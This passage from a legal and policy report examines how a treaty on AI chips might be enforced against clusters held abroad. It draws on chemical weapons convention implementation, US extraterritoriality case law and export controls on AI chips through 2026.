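Paragraph 2 of Article VII also requires parties to give each other legal assistance. The secretariat's 1998 note lists what a state might request, including witness statements, extradition, and searches and seizures. The home state can thus ask the host to seize evidence or arrest a suspect rather than try to do so itself. The note warns that the host will often require the conduct to be a crime under both states' laws, and that very different penalties could also prevent cooperation. For chips, parties would need to agree on the threshold for a covered cluster.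 If one state set it at 16 H100-equivalents and another at 100, the second might be unable to help the first with a cluster of 50, because its own law would not cover it.

The only power a home state has in a non-party state is its power over people. Two features of the chemical weapons clauses show how to use that power as fully as possible.

The kit's clause on nationals abroad covers omissions as well as acts, and the offences include failure to make a required declaration. Read literally, the clause would require a national who ran a chemical plant abroad to declare it to his home authorities. States may not read it that way, because the Convention's declaration system mainly covers facilities on a party's own territory. A chip statute could remove this doubt with one sentence stating whether the duty to declare applies abroad.

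The 1996 model legislation forbids anyone to own, possess or retain a chemical weapon, or to transfer one to anybody, and applies these bans to nationals abroad. It adds the words "own" and "possess", which are not in the Convention's basic prohibitions, so that the law will work against terrorists. A national who owns such a weapon abroad commits an offence by keeping it and another by selling it, so he has to destroy it or find an authority that may lawfully take it.

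A chip statute could work the same way. It could forbid nationals to own an undeclared cluster anywhere, and forbid them to sell it except to an approved facility. That would turn the surrender duty into a prohibition and, unlike the 1961 gold rules, would not let owners comply by selling to any buyer they chose. The statute would also need a defence of inability like the one in Britain's section 30, since an owner without an export licence would otherwise be guilty every day for as long as he owned the chips. Allowing that owner to switch the cluster off under seal would, in many cases, give him a lawful alternative.

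### Weapons that belong to a state

The Convention places heavier duties on governments than on private persons. Article I requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons and production facilities that it owns or possesses, or that are in any place under its jurisdiction or control. Because ownership alone is enough, a party remains responsible for its own stock on another state's territory. A separate paragraph requires each party to destroy the chemical weapons it has abandoned on another party's territory.

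Two states can therefore have duties for the same shell, one because it owns the shell and the other because the shell is on its territory. The Convention requires a party with another state's weapons on its territory to make the fullest efforts to have them removed within a year. If they are not removed, the party can ask for help with destroying them.

The MIRI draft's consolidation duty applies to clusters within a party's jurisdiction. A chip treaty could add an ownership rule for governments, like the one in Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This rule would cover a defence ministry's servers at an overseas base, or a state-owned laboratory's cluster in a foreign data centre, without any dispute about corporate nationality. Partly state-owned companies would need a separate rule.

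Japan's work in China is the main example of a state carrying out such a duty abroad. The Japanese army left large numbers of chemical munitions there at the end of the Second World War. Under the Convention's rules on abandoned weapons, the state that left them must provide the money, technology, experts and facilities, and the state where they lie must give appropriate cooperation. In a memorandum of July 1999, Japan accepted its duty to destroy the weapons and agreed to respect Chinese law while doing so, and China agreed to let the destruction take place on its territory.

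Destruction began at Nanjing in 2010 and at Haerbaling, the largest burial site, in Jilin province, in 2014. The Convention originally set a deadline of 2007, which the parties extended more than once. The work took far longer than the treaty had allowed, even with a willing host, a clear duty and a government paying for it.

Much of the delay arose because crews had to dig up corroded shells and destroy them safely, which would not be necessary with an H100. The legal arrangement is easier to apply to chips. The weapons did not have to leave China, and Japan needed no power to enforce its own law there. A home state could similarly pay for a cluster to be monitored or disabled where it stands, under an agreement that gives the host's law priority. But China wanted the shells gone, while a host that wants the computing power would ask for something in return, perhaps the right to keep using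 the chips under inspection.

### How many parties have legislated

The OPCW has measured national laws against different lists over the years, so its figures show a trend but do not form a single series.

| Date | Parties | What the OPCW counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | 119 | Laws that extended penalties to nationals abroad, among the texts reviewed | 18 |
| September 2003 | 153 | Laws covering all key areas, including nationals abroad | 51 (33%) |
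| July 2012 | 188 | Laws that extended penalties to nationals abroad | 116 (62%) |
| July 2025 | 193 | Laws covering all "initial measures", including penal law that applies abroad | 130 (67%) |

The early figures were low partly because governments did not report. Eighteen months after the Convention entered into force, only 40 parties had told the OPCW anything about their legislation. For the OPCW's *Report on National Implementation Measures* (2003), the secretariat wrote to 97 governments, followed up by fax, e-mail and telephone, and received 33 replies. In a paper for the Convention's first review conference that year, the United Kingdom repeated the secretariat's priorities for national laws, one of which was that the laws apply to nationals abroad.

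Some states had a criminal ban but did not extend it to their nationals abroad. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) recorded 132 parties with penalties for breaking the basic prohibitions and 116 that had applied their penal law to nationals abroad. Bahrain, for example, had the prohibitions, the penalties and a full definition of chemical weapons, but no clause on its nationals in other countries. The secretariat had explained in 1998 that almost every state accepts that it may prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad, but many do so only for particular offences, so the implementing statute has to cover nationals abroad expressly.

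By July 2025, 166 parties had reported some implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Of these, 130 had all the initial measures, two more than a year earlier, and 36 had only some. At least 130 parties therefore have penal law that applies abroad. The remaining 27 parties had no legislation or had not reported any, and only nine of them answered the OPCW's latest request for information. Governments report on their own laws, and the OPCW generally carries forward the old entry for a state that does not reply. The figures also do not show whether anyone has been prosecuted for conduct abroad.

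Twenty-eight years after the Convention took effect, about a third of its parties had still not reported a complete basic statute. The MIRI draft would give its parties 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters. Some of the slow parties to the Convention have little chemical industry and may have seen no urgency, and states with many AI chips would probably have larger legal staffs and stronger reasons to act. But an owner trying to keep its chips would need only one slow party with adequate electricity. That state would have a treaty duty to collect the chips but no domestic law for doing so. Until it passed one, the owner's home state might be the only government able to put pressure on the owner.

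## How US statutes and courts extend duties to conduct and property abroad, 1991–2025

To pressure a chip owner abroad, a government first needs a statute that covers the owner, and the US Congress has the power to write one. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an American who had moved to France in 1924 still owed allegiance to the United States and had to obey any of its laws that applied to him there. The Court also held that Congress may order absent citizens to return. The decision helps support a surrender duty because an order to return and an order to hand over chips both require a citizen abroad to act.

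Congress must also make clear that it is using this power. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, US courts read a federal statute as applying only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. A surrender statute that is unclear about its reach could therefore leave out chips abroad that Congress had the power to cover.

### From *Aramco* to *Abitron*

The modern cases begin with *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against an engineer named Boureslan. A subsidiary of the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) hired him in Houston in 1979, and a year later he moved to Saudi Arabia to work for Aramco itself, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Dhahran. Aramco dismissed him in 1984, and he sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. He lost even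 though he and Aramco were both American and Aramco conceded that Congress could have protected him.

Boureslan relied on the statute's definition of commerce, which included trade "between a State and any place outside thereof". The majority answered that many statutes contained this standard wording and that courts had never applied any of them abroad because of it. Boureslan also pointed to a clause exempting employers of aliens outside the United States, which seemed pointless if the statute applied only within the United States. The majority said that on his reading, a French company that hired an American in France would have to follow US employment law. It also noted that Congress had given the enforcing agency no power to demand evidence from abroad and had not addressed conflicts between Title VII and foreign law. Three dissenters thought the Court should have weighed all the evidence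 of what Congress intended instead of demanding a clear statement.

Lower courts continued to apply the securities laws to foreign deals with enough conduct or effects in the United States. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010). Australian investors had bought shares in an Australian bank and sued in New York over an alleged fraud at the bank's Florida subsidiary. The shares did not trade on any US exchange. The Court said that "when a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none". The events in Florida were not enough to sustain the claim, because nearly every such case involves some activity in the United States and the law's focus was on buying and selling securities there.

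*Morrison* also confirmed that the presumption applies even when there is no risk of conflict with foreign law. A chip statute would therefore need clear wording to reach hardware abroad, even in countries that had joined the treaty and wanted the chips surrendered.

In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016, text on FindLaw), the European Community and 26 of its member states accused an American tobacco group of taking part in a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The Supreme Court set out a two-step test for deciding such cases. A court first asks whether Congress clearly and affirmatively indicated that the provision applies abroad. If Congress did not, the court identifies the provision's focus and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

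The racketeering law passed the first step in part, because it was built on a list of other crimes, some of which Congress had expressly extended abroad. A separate clause let "any person" whose business or property the racketeering had injured sue for triple damages, but the Europeans lost because the majority found nothing in that clause about injuries abroad. Justice Ginsburg objected that the clause covered any violation of the racketeering law and that the defendants had run the scheme from the United States.

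*Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) concerned an American maker of remote controls that had won about $96 million from foreign companies for using its trademarks around the world. US trademark law defines commerce as all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate. The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted in *Aramco* that this definition was broad enough to reach abroad, but in *Abitron* it held that the definition did not rebut the presumption against extraterritoriality. A drafter therefore cannot safely copy broad wording just because an older case approved it.

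The standard for applying a statute abroad may also have become stricter. Bookman (2016), in *Agora*, observed that the words "affirmatively and unmistakably" in *RJR Nabisco* may be more restrictive than *Morrison*'s "clear indication", and the Supreme Court repeated those words in *Abitron*.

### Wording that would reach chips abroad

A duty on "any person who owns AI chips" would probably fail the first step, since the Court has held that the word "any" is not enough. The second step would depend on what a court took to be the statute's focus. Suppose an owner in Seattle has servers in Dublin. If the focus is handing over or monitoring the chips, the relevant conduct would take place in Ireland, and the owner would have no duty to surrender them. The duty to declare them is less clear, because the owner could file the declaration from Seattle, and the government could argue that the failure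 to file happened there.

If a statute does not say that it applies abroad, the government could not easily apply it to foreign conduct by showing that the conduct endangers people in the United States. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Holds that Trademark Statute Applies Only to Domestic Conduct* explained that the companies in *Abitron* made and marked their products abroad, although sales destined for American customers could have caused confusion in the United States. The majority based its decision on where the conduct took place. Training a model in Dublin would likewise be foreign conduct, even if the model threatened people in Seattle.

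Congress has often stated explicitly that a law applies abroad. *RJR Nabisco* cites a money-laundering rule that covers offences "outside the United States" by a "United States person", and laws on assassination that state "there is extraterritorial jurisdiction over the conduct prohibited by this section". *Aramco* cites the Export Administration Act of 1979, whose definition of a United States person included foreign subsidiaries that a domestic company "controlled in fact". A chip statute could include a clause such as "This section applies to AI chips located outside the United States that a United States person owns, possesses or controls." Its definition of a United States person should then expressly include foreign branches and controlled foreign subsidiaries.

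One such clause may not extend the whole statute abroad. When Congress extends a provision abroad, the U.S. Supreme Court limits the extension to that provision's terms. If only the declaration clause mentioned foreign chips, an owner could argue that the handover and penalty clauses applied only at home. The Court also tests private remedies separately, partly because private suits have no prosecutor who can decline a case to avoid diplomatic trouble. A drafter who wants private persons to be able to sue over foreign clusters would have to provide for it expressly. *Aramco* also suggests including powers to demand records from abroad, naming a court where the government can sue owners who live abroad, and setting a rule for conflicts with foreign law.

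Even when a statute says clearly where it applies, a court may read its other terms narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons ban in section 229 against a Pennsylvania woman who had spread toxic chemicals on another woman's car, mailbox and door handle, causing a minor thumb burn. The ban's wording seemed to cover any harmful use of a toxic chemical, but six Justices held that Congress had not clearly shown it meant to reach a local assault that state law already covered. The other three thought the ban plainly covered her conduct and exceeded Congress's constitutional powers.

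*Bond* was about the division of power between the federal government and the states, but it also shows the risk of implementing a treaty with a definition so broad that it covers things the negotiators never had in mind. A ban on undeclared "AI chips" could cover a student's gaming computer. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would avoid most of that problem if Congress put it in the statute itself.

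### Congress's answer to *Aramco*

Congress reversed the result of *Aramco* in November 1991, eight months after the judgment. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Exemption*, is a short model for reaching foreign subsidiaries through their parents. If an employer controls a corporation formed in another country, the law presumes that the employer engaged in any discrimination the corporation commits. An employee can therefore sue the American parent without bringing the foreign company into a US court.

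The amendment excludes the foreign operations of a foreign employer that no American employer controls, so it does not cover the French company in the majority's example. It also keeps the old exemption for aliens working outside the United States.

Courts decide whether an employer controls a foreign corporation by looking at four factors:

- how far their operations are interrelated
- whether they have common management
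- whether control of labour relations is centralised
- whether they have common ownership or financial control.

The section sets no ownership percentage and assigns no weights to the factors. A data-centre company wholly owned by an American parent that supplies its budget, managers and computing work would almost certainly meet the test. But if an American company owns half the shares in a joint venture that hires its own staff and sells capacity to outside customers, a court could decide either way.

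For chips, the factor on labour relations would need a substitute, perhaps control over the hardware, meaning who buys it, schedules its work and can switch it off. That would help identify a parent that runs a foreign cluster through a company in which it owns few shares. But a chip owner with 120 days to comply needs to know early whether it controls a subsidiary, while an employer can wait for a court to decide. A statute could presume control above 50 per cent of the shares and apply the factors to smaller holdings.

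Congress used nearly the same test in the law on veterans' return to civilian jobs. The text in J. J. Keller's *Veterans' benefits* covers a foreign "entity" that is "incorporated or otherwise organized" abroad, while Title VII refers only to a corporation. A chip statute should use "entity" because partnerships and trusts can also own data centres.

That section of the U.S. Code does not specify whether the parent can rebut the presumption against it by showing that it tried to stop the discrimination. A surrender statute should settle the point by adding the defence of inability from section 30 of Britain's Exchange Control Act, and should require the parent to prove what it did to obtain compliance.

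### An exception a host state could exploit

Title VII also excuses an employer when compliance would cause it, or a corporation it controls, to violate the law of the country where the workplace is. Congress had earlier put a similar exception in the age discrimination law, and the Supreme Court cited that exception in *Aramco* as evidence of how Congress handles conflicts with foreign law when it applies a statute abroad.

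If a rule on chips used the same wording, a host state could excuse every American owner on its territory by refusing export licences, and an owner might quietly ask it to do so. A narrower exception would excuse only the act the host state prohibited, and only while the prohibition lasted. An owner who could not export a cluster would still have to declare it, switch it off if local law allowed, and keep applying for the licence.

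The exception's scope also depends on which country's law it names. For example, an American company's Dutch subsidiary might keep servers in Norway. An exception that referred only to the law of the country where the chips were would not cover a Dutch or European Union prohibition that bound the subsidiary because of where it was formed. The European Union's blocking statute binds companies on that basis. A drafter could extend the exception to the subsidiary's own law, but that would give owners a reason to form subsidiaries in states whose prohibitions would excuse them from the duty.

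### Orders about data and property abroad

US courts can also order a person under their jurisdiction to act on property abroad. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. The government argued that Microsoft could retrieve the emails and hand them over without leaving the United States. Microsoft replied that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not authorise warrants for data abroad. In 2016 the Second Circuit applied *Morrison* and ruled for Microsoft, reasoning that the law's focus was privacy and that the invasion of privacy would occur in Ireland.

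The Supreme Court heard the dispute in February 2018, but Congress settled it the next month by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data is outside the United States. The duty depends on the provider's power over the data, so moving files to another country does not end it.

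This test would suit a duty to declare chips or turn them off remotely, if an American parent company can see its Irish subsidiary's inventory and has the passwords to its servers. It would fit a duty to move the hardware less well, because nobody can retrieve chips from a desk in the United States the way Microsoft could retrieve the emails.

The CLOUD Act also lets a provider challenge an order on the basis of comity, the respect that courts give to other states' laws and interests. Within 14 days, the provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a foreign government that has a qualifying data agreement with the United States. The court considers both governments' interests, the likely penalties abroad,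 the importance of the data and other ways to get it.

This procedure benefits only governments with such an agreement, although providers can still raise ordinary comity arguments in cases involving other countries. A surrender statute could likewise reserve its formal procedure for states that had joined the treaty. That would reward membership, but it would exclude from the procedure the owners most likely to face a real conflict, who would have chips in non-party states.

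New York's highest court applied the same idea to physical property in *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009). Koehler had won a judgment of about $2 million against a Bermuda resident whose share certificates the bank held in Bermuda. The court held, by four votes to three, that a New York court with personal jurisdiction over the bank (authority over it as a party) could issue a turnover order requiring it to bring the certificates to New York. A government might seek a similar power over an American data-centre operator that holds chips for someone else. But a shipment of H100s would be harder to deliver than share certificates, which a bank can send by courier and which export law is much less likely to stop.

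The same court limited these orders in 2013, when it refused to make the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce turn over money held by a Caribbean subsidiary that it owned about 92 per cent of. The New York statute covered property in a bank's "possession or custody", and the legislature had left out the word "control". The CLOUD Act includes that word, and a surrender statute aimed at subsidiaries should too.

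Another New York rule treats a bank's branches as separate entities for some purposes. In *Motorola Credit v. Standard Chartered Bank* (2014), the court held that a notice served on the bank's New York branch did not freeze accounts at its branches abroad. The rule concerns banks and does not necessarily apply to a technology company's data centres. Congress could prevent companies from invoking it by stating that an order to any office of a company covers its chips at all of its branches.

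### When foreign law excuses a failure to comply

In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss holding company sued to recover property worth more than $100 million that the US government had seized as enemy property during the Second World War. The trial court ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities prohibited their disclosure and took formal control of them. The company obtained permission to release about 190,000 documents but could not produce the rest, and the trial court dismissed its claim.

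The Supreme Court agreed that the trial court could order the company to produce the records despite Swiss law, but reversed the dismissal. The company had been unable to comply, and the lower courts had not found that it acted in bad faith or conspired with the Swiss authorities to block disclosure. The trial court could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records.

The decision suggests that a foreign export ban may affect a chip owner's penalty without cancelling the surrender order. A court could leave the order in place without penalizing an owner who had sought an export licence in good faith, and require the owner to hand over the chips as soon as the host state allowed them to leave. An owner who had asked the host state to refuse the licence would have a much weaker case for avoiding a penalty.

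The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, summarises the defence of foreign state compulsion in its *Restatement (Fourth)* of foreign relations law (2018). US courts may excuse a violation, or reduce the penalty, if foreign law compelled it, the person would probably face severe sanctions for breaking that law, and the person tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The previous edition, from 1987, stated a stronger general rule that a state may not require a person to do something in another country that is illegal there.

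The newer version leaves more to judges and is easier to reconcile with *Rogers*, but it gives owners less certainty. Two owners in the same country could receive different penalties if one asked for a licence on the first day and the other waited until the deadline. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by listing what counts as good faith, such as reporting the conflict promptly, applying for a licence and accepting monitoring until the chips can move. It could also deny the defence to anyone who moved chips to a state with an export ban after the surrender bill became public.

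### Personal jurisdiction after *Fuld*

All these powers over persons require a court to have personal jurisdiction. That is easy to establish over an American parent but much harder over a foreign subsidiary with no office or business in the United States. Before 2025, federal appeals courts generally read the Constitution as requiring a defendant in a federal case to have much the same link to the United States as a defendant in a state court must have to that state.

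The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* in June 2025. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank, and their relatives, had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. A 2019 statute treated both bodies as having accepted the jurisdiction of US courts if they made certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or conducted certain activities in the United States. The Court upheld the statute without dissent. It reasoned that the federal government, unlike a state, has authority over foreign affairs, so the limits on state courts do not apply to federal courts in the same way.

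Congress could now try a similar provision for American-controlled foreign companies that keep undeclared clusters. It is uncertain whether courts would accept one based only on ownership. The 2019 statute named two defendants and applied to conduct closely connected with the United States and its foreign policy, and the Court did not decide how much further Congress could go. A foreign subsidiary that trains models for its American parent has a stronger connection to the United States than one that serves only local customers.

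*Fuld* also does not help the government collect from a subsidiary that has no assets in the United States. With most subsidiaries, the government would find a claim against the American parent more useful.

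## Export and re-export controls that follow the chip, 2020–2026

The US Export Administration Regulations attach to the chips, so they can still apply when a cluster has no American owner and a claim against an American parent is no use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the regulations, can require a licence to ship an AI chip from one foreign country to another even if the seller and the buyer are both foreign. Since November 2026 it has also claimed control over some of what foreign data centres do with chips they already have. But the Bureau designed these rules to keep hardware away from certain users, not to collect it from its owners.

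### How a foreign-made chip comes under US law

The regulations cover goods outside the United States on three main grounds:

- The goods are of US origin. They stay covered wherever they are and however often they change hands.
- The goods are foreign-made but contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. For most goods and destinations, the minimum is 25 per cent of their value.
- The goods are foreign-made, but the maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. This is the foreign direct product rule.

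The direct product rule can cover goods with no US content, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The rule matters most for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones.

The Bureau showed how powerful the rule could be in 2020 by extending it to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei with American software or equipment. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, stopped shipping to Huawei that September. European governments had resisted the 1982 pipeline controls, which relied partly on the same idea, but Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, and TSMC needed American equipment to run its factories.

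In October 2023 the Bureau combined the direct product rule with a test of corporate nationality. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), suppliers now needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to or for a company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches.

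### One chip from California to Malaysia

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data centre in Malaysia installs it. The tests apply in this order.

1. The chip is foreign-made, because its factory is in Taiwan. The Californian design does not make it a US-origin good. If the supplier sent it through the United States, however, the regulations would cover it when it left.
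2. The chip may contain little or no American hardware, so the test for US content probably does not cover it either.
3. The direct product rule does cover it. The factory relies on American software and equipment, and the design files probably count as US technology too. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that such a chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.
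4. The identity of the designer matters before the chip leaves Taiwan. Since November 2026 a factory has needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country unless the Bureau's rules treat their designer as "approved" or "authorized". A large Californian designer would probably qualify. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that an Israeli designer without existing approval would not.
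5. The destination and the buyer then determine whether anyone needs a licence to send the chip to Malaysia.

According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 suppliers needed licences to send chips to about 40 countries, and to sell them to Chinese-headquartered buyers and other restricted companies anywhere. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone else. The outcome for Malaysia now depends on the buyer. The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which the Bureau never enforced.

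| Buyer in Malaysia | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | No licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a US company | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence | Licence |

All three buyers could be Malaysian companies under *Barcelona Traction*, but the Bureau treats them differently based on where their ultimate parents are headquartered. Malaysia has less reason to object when this test helps a local subsidiary than when it requires the subsidiary to give something up.

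The monthly reports resemble the first stage of a surrender duty. They must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. A government that kept the reports would have a partial list of American-owned chips in five countries. Unlike the register in the MIRI draft, this list would omit chips installed before the rule and would record shipments rather than current holdings.

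### Controls on chips already in use

The November rule also covers renting. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to restricted companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, that is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. It is nearly 50 times the MIRI draft's threshold for a covered cluster. Linked sites are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by dividing the chips between two buildings.

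If a data centre starts providing that much computing power to a restricted company after installing the chips, its owner or operator needs the Bureau's authorisation. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. This may be the closest US law has come to regulating a foreign owner's continued use of chips it acquired lawfully. But the owner can comply by dropping the customer, and can then keep the hardware and rent it to someone else.

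The Bureau depends on suppliers to make these controls work. Suppliers must tell foreign buyers that a later change of use may need authorisation, and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A Malaysian operator that ignores American inspectors may therefore still answer questions from the company that sells it servers.

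The Bureau's power to do all this is doubtful. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when the Bureau issued the rule.

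The Bureau also says part of the restriction is not new. Its 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, without saying whether that included a company that only rented them. In the November rule, the Bureau said this wording had always covered a restricted company that was the main remote user, using more than half of the computing power. It told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since Chinese companies had for years appeared free to rent chips abroad.

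A surrender statute should avoid that dispute by stating from the start whether "holder" includes a customer that rents.

### Rules on what Americans do abroad

Section 744.6 of the regulations controls the activities of US persons, even when the regulations do not cover the goods involved. For this purpose, US persons are citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A separately formed foreign subsidiary is not a US person, although an American who works for it is.

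In October 2022 the Bureau used this power to bar US persons without a licence from supporting factories in China that made certain advanced chips. The ban applied to them "wherever located", as Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* notes. An American engineer in Shanghai could break US law by working on a Chinese machine that contained nothing American.

A ban on Americans helping to run an undeclared cluster would be a useful addition to a chip statute. As chipmakers outside the United States come to depend less on US technology, the direct product rule will cover fewer of their chips, but the ban would still bind the cluster's American directors and engineers. Like the ban on assistance in chemical weapons laws, it could deprive the cluster of skilled staff. The statute would also need to let those Americans help with a lawful shutdown or surrender.

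### Headquarters, quotas and ownership

The most ambitious use of corporate nationality was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), most companies had to comply from 15 May 2025. Companies in 18 favoured countries and territories could generally receive chips without an individual licence if their headquarters and ultimate parent were also in that group or in the United States, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany did not qualify.

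For most other countries, the rule set a national quota of about 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reported that businesses could get around these limits by agreeing to security and human rights standards. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the favoured group.

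The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the Bureau formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Its quotas show how a government might distribute chips by country and company, but because they were not enforced, there is no record of how owners or host states would have responded. The quotas limited new deliveries, so they would not have reduced any country's existing stock.

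In September 2025 the Bureau introduced a control based on a company's ownership rather than its headquarters. The Entity List names foreign parties that can receive certain American goods only under licence. Traditionally, a listed company's branches shared its restrictions, but its legally distinct subsidiaries did not. The Affiliates Rule, in force from 29 September, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties.

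The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 per cent of a third company. Together they meet the threshold, although neither could run the third company alone. The rule depends only on ownership, so it does not cover a company in which a listed party owns 40 per cent, even if that party controls it through board seats or management rights.

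Adding stakes together could help with joint ventures. If American, Japanese and Emirati companies each owned a third of a data centre, no national ownership test set at 50 per cent would cover it. If the United States and Japan both joined a chip treaty, their statutes could combine the stakes of all the parties' nationals, and the American and Japanese shares would total two-thirds. The treaty would then have to specify which state orders the surrender. Control would still need a separate test, because an owner could cut its share to 49 per cent and keep the right to appoint the managers.

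The Affiliates Rule had been in effect for six weeks when the administration suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a truce in which China suspended its own export controls on rare earth minerals. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025), the older distinction between branches and subsidiaries applies again during the suspension.

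On 9 November 2026 the Bureau extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the truce is also due to expire. The rule will return then unless the Bureau acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the Bureau has not said whether it will change the rule. An administration that can suspend a rule on subsidiaries in exchange for minerals could do the same with a surrender duty. Congress would need to limit that power if it wanted owners and other states to rely on the duty.

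### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with sales of chips, the Chip Security Act with their location, and the MATCH Act with allied countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China. None had become law, and the defence bill still had to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the texts had changed little in the negotiations and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

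The OVERWATCH Act began as a response to a change in China policy. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to export certain chips there. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the bill as an adaptation of the procedure for arms sales, under which Congress gets advance notice of a sale and can try to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, also in January.

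The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, would make the Commerce Department require a licence for covered chips going to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The department would have to refuse licences for the most powerful chips. Existing licences for covered chips would end on enactment, which would stop further shipments under them, but the bill does not require Chinese companies to return chips they received under those licences.

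The bill would make exports easier for "trusted United States persons". These companies and their subsidiaries could send chips to most countries without the usual licences, if the chips remained under their "ownership and control" once in operation. The main conditions for a trusted company would be:

- security standards for buildings, networks, remote access, repair and disposal
- no more than half of its total computing power in covered chips outside the United States
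- no more than 10 per cent of its ultimate ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern
- strong checks on customers, and a yearly audit or attestation.

A surrender statute could build on this arrangement more easily than on any other part of the export rules. The Commerce Department would know who the companies were and could check their records. If Congress added a condition that companies promise to surrender or declare foreign chips on demand, each company would accept the duty in exchange for a valuable privilege, as American shipowners did when they wanted permission to change flags. The promise would also cover subsidiaries from the day they received the chips.

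The Senate text has gaps that a surrender statute would need to close. It does not define "subsidiary", so it is unclear whether a half-owned joint venture qualifies. It also does not cover a trusted company's later sale of the subsidiary. A surrender promise would need to require permission for such a sale. Otherwise the company could use it to put the subsidiary out of the state's reach, as Paribas did with its Swiss business in 1981.

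The final version may treat foreign data centres more strictly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. Pressure for the bills had grown in November amid allegations about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China.

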